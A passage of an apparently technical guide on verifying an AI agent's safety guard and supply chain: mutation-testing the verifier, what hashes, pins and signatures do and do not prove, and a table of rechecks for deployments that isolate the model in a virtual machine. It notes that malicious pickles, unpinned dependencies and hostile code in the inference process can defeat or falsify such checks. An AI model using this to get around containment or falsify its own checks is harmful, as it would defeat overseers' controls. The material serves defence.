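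The verification row needs a different test. The engineer can change the guard so that it always returns yes, then confirm that the verifier rejects the program. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes similar changes automatically by disabling conditions and statements. If a damaged program still passes, either the specification is too weak or the verification tools are faulty.

### What pins, hashes and signatures establish

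Pinning a component means fixing the exact version that a system installs. A version number alone may not be enough, because a publisher can sometimes replace the files without changing the number. Pinning to a hash, a short value computed from a file's bytes, is safer. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose the engineer reviewed the file b₀ and recorded its hash, h. Before loading a file b, the agent computes its hash, H(b). The argument then has two parts:

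- If H(b) = h, then b = b₀.
- Loading b₀ changes nothing except m.

The hash supports only the first part. The second needs separate evidence, such as a review of the file or a restricted loader, because checking the hash ensures only that the agent loads the same file every time, even if that file is a malicious pickle.

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved the file. That person may have been dishonest or mistaken, or an attacker may have stolen the key. Some projects also sign a record of the source code and process they used to build their software. Metere points out that a malicious build can have just as valid a record as a harmless one.

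Hashes are still valuable, especially in the first deployment, because they narrow the claim from every pickle the agent might load to a single file. A reviewer can list everything that file imports, calls and changes, but also has to examine the functions it calls and pin the libraries that contain them.

In the second deployment, the hashes of the agent's code and of the software that sets up the virtual machine matter more than the hash of the weights, which doesn't affect the guard's property.

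Pinning can miss files, such as Python code that an auto_map entry imports from another repository. Pinning vLLM does not by itself pin PyTorch, Jinja and the other libraries it uses. The engineer therefore needs a list of every file the running system loads. Those files should be on storage that the inference software cannot write to, so nobody can replace one between the hash check and the load.

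A pinned version also keeps its flaws. When CVE-2026-24747 became public, a pinned copy of PyTorch 2.9 still had the same bytes, but there was now evidence that its restricted loader was unsafe.

### When to check the statement again

Some changes affect only a few rows of the statement, and the two deployments differ in how much work each change requires.

| Event | Pickle in the agent's process | Safetensors in a virtual machine |
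|---|---|---|
| New weights for the same model | Review the new file and record its hash | No check needed for the guard's property |
| New model family | Review its code, tokenizer, template and output parser | Confirm that the server needs no new ports or shared directories |
| New parser or server version | Review and test it, along with any libraries that changed | Test the boundary again, and check that the decoder still accepts ordinary replies |
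| New feature, such as images or a shared cache | Review every program that reads the new data | Check for new connections, and update the decoder if replies change |
| New graphics driver | Review the advisories and repeat the tests | Confirm that the card still belongs only to the virtual machine |
| Change to the host, its firewall or the virtual machine software | Review what changed in the host | Repeat the tests from inside the virtual machine |
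| Change to the agent's code, the property or the verifier | Run the proof and the test with a faulty guard | The same |
| New security advisory | Find out whether the flaw can change anything except r | The same, but only for flaws outside the virtual machine or in its boundary |

A backup model needs its own statement if it runs elsewhere or uses different software.

A program can do much of this checking at startup. In Metere's system, the runtime repeats the analysis of each skill at startup, because the skill may have changed since its author signed it. If the results differ from the signed record, the runtime no longer treats the skill as formally verified. The example agent could similarly compare its files, versions, open ports and shared directories with the trust statement, and refuse to start if anything differs. This check has to run before the agent loads any model file and outside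 the inference process, because hostile code already running could falsify the result.
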